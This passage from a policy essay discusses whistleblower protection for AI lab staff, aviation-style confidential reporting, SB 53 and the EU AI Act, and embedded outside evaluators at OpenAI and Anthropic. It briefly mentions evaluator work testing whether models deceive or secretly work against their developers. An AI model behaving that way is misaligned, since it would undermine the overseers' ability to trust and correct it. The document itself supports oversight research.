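The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects the identity of people who report safety problems. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify someone. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone. According to the FAA, NASA has never broken this confidentiality.

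The FAA may still learn about the same mistake in another way, for example from a controller who saw a plane at the wrong altitude. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She broke the rule by accident.
- She sent NASA a report within 10 days.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
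- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

Confidentiality also has limits. NASA passes reports about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports about accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, without first removing the names.

The number of reports cannot serve as an accident rate, because reporting is voluntary and the programme excludes accidents. Pilots may also file more reports when they expect the FAA to be strict, because penalties are then more likely and a report protects against them. Counts from the public database are even less reliable, because fewer than 20% of reports get into it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Even if 10,000 people filed reports every year, the database could gain 1,500 entries one year and 1,900 the next.

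The system's history is good evidence that an outside body can collect reports for decades without exposing the people who make them. It is harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because the whole country got it at once, leaving no similar group to compare.

The FAA's promise does not bind airlines. Staff at AI developers have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, so an AI version would also need a promise from employers. A developer could agree not to punish anyone who accidentally broke a rule on sensitive information and reported it within 10 days. Such a promise might have protected the OpenAI researcher who said she opened an executive's email by mistake and reported it within minutes, if her account is right.

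Hiding who made a report would also be harder than in aviation, because perhaps only four people have seen a given test result, whereas thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake. The outside body could delay non-urgent warnings or combine reports from several companies, but colleagues might still guess who made the report.

AI has no equivalent of NASA's role. OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports, but they go to the company, so an employee who uses it has to trust her employer to protect her identity, even if she doubts that it will.

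### Making retaliation illegal

Legal protection gives an employee a remedy if her employer finds out that she complained. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

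SB 53 covers a disclosure if the employee reasonably believes that the developer has violated the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks, so skipping a test that the framework requires could count as a violation. They must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on how the company is handling the report.

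In the European Union, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. The protection covers current and former employees, the self-employed, and staff of contractors and suppliers. They can report inside the company or to a public authority. Going public is protected only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent.

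In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress. His bill covered contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It also protected warnings about serious dangers even when no law had been broken. The "right to warn" letter had criticized existing protections for leaving out such warnings.

Three cases show how much depends on who someone is and whom she tells.

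If a tester in San Francisco tells her manager that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a month later she is one of 50 people the company lays off, SB 53 probably covers her. She has to show that her warning contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have laid her off anyway. That demanding standard should make it harder for a manager to hide retaliation inside a layoff. Records from a staffing review would help settle the matter. If the review listed her as the only person able to run the biological tests, the company would find it hard to explain why it chose her.

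Her position would be much weaker if she had said only that the testing felt rushed, because rushed testing may break no written rule and she may not have had enough evidence of a catastrophic risk. Much of the harm job insecurity could do to testing is of this kind.

SB 53 would probably not protect a contract rater in California who warns that the rating guidelines let dangerous answers through. She works for a contractor rather than the developer, and her job doesn't include managing the risk of critical incidents. A rater in Europe would have a better chance of protection, provided she reasonably believed that the problem violated the AI Act. In California, where much of the industry is based, the people with the least secure jobs in AI therefore have some of the weakest protection.

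The third person is an employee who sends confidential test results to METR without clear permission. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people she can tell, and European law would not normally treat an evaluator as a public authority. She would be safer sending the results to California's attorney general, even if METR's staff would understand them better. Lawmakers could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list. A developer could act sooner by stating in writing what its staff may share and with whom.

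SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured whether AI staff speak up more because of it. In other industries, legal protection worked best where fired workers could win punitive damages.

### Bringing in outside evaluators

An evaluator employed by another organization can disagree with an AI developer without risking her salary or unvested shares. The developer cannot lay her off, though it can usually end her access. If the developer has cut its own testers, she may also notice problems that the remaining staff no longer have time to look for.

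OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September 2026 that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Signatories agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but President Trump called the agreement only "morally binding". After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues worried that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR.

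OpenAI continued that work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), who reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

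At least one assessor, Transluce, agrees about the shortfall. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing how well the company tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. It can give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

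OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Anthropic has gone further, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

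Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks assessing AI's role in Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and explained where redactions affected them, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning.

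Neither programme could replace a large testing team, and a developer that laid off ten testers because it had outside evaluators would do far less testing. Apollo's six people will do 24 person-months of work at OpenAI, the equivalent of two full-time employees for a year. They will study a few questions in depth, while a company's own testers have to examine every new model.

Evaluators can also come to depend on the companies they assess. Transluce is not charging OpenAI for the pilot, but it hopes for deeper access in 2027, so it has some reason to avoid displeasing the company. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

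Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Yet its evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. An evaluator can best afford to lose a developer as a client if it works for several developers and gets most of its money from other sources.

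Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, objects that a developer in a voluntary scheme can share what it likes and hide the rest. The Illinois law reduces this problem by requiring large developers to hire an auditor every year, but the auditor still has to know what to ask for.

Evaluators need to hear from employees, who know which tests their team recently dropped and which results still bother them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing." She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

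Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how fear could still keep information from an outsider. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Apollo also may not publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These rules may prevent leaks and errors, but a tester who is afraid of her manager would have to reveal herself to the company before she could explain the problem to Apollo. The aviation system avoids this by keeping the pilot's name from the body that could punish her.

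Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. That should make conversations easier, though an employee who expects layoffs may still not want her manager to see her approach an evaluator. Evaluators could protect her by privately interviewing everyone on a testing team, or a random selection of its members, and asking them all the same questions. The company would then know that she had spoken to METR, but not that she had raised a problem.
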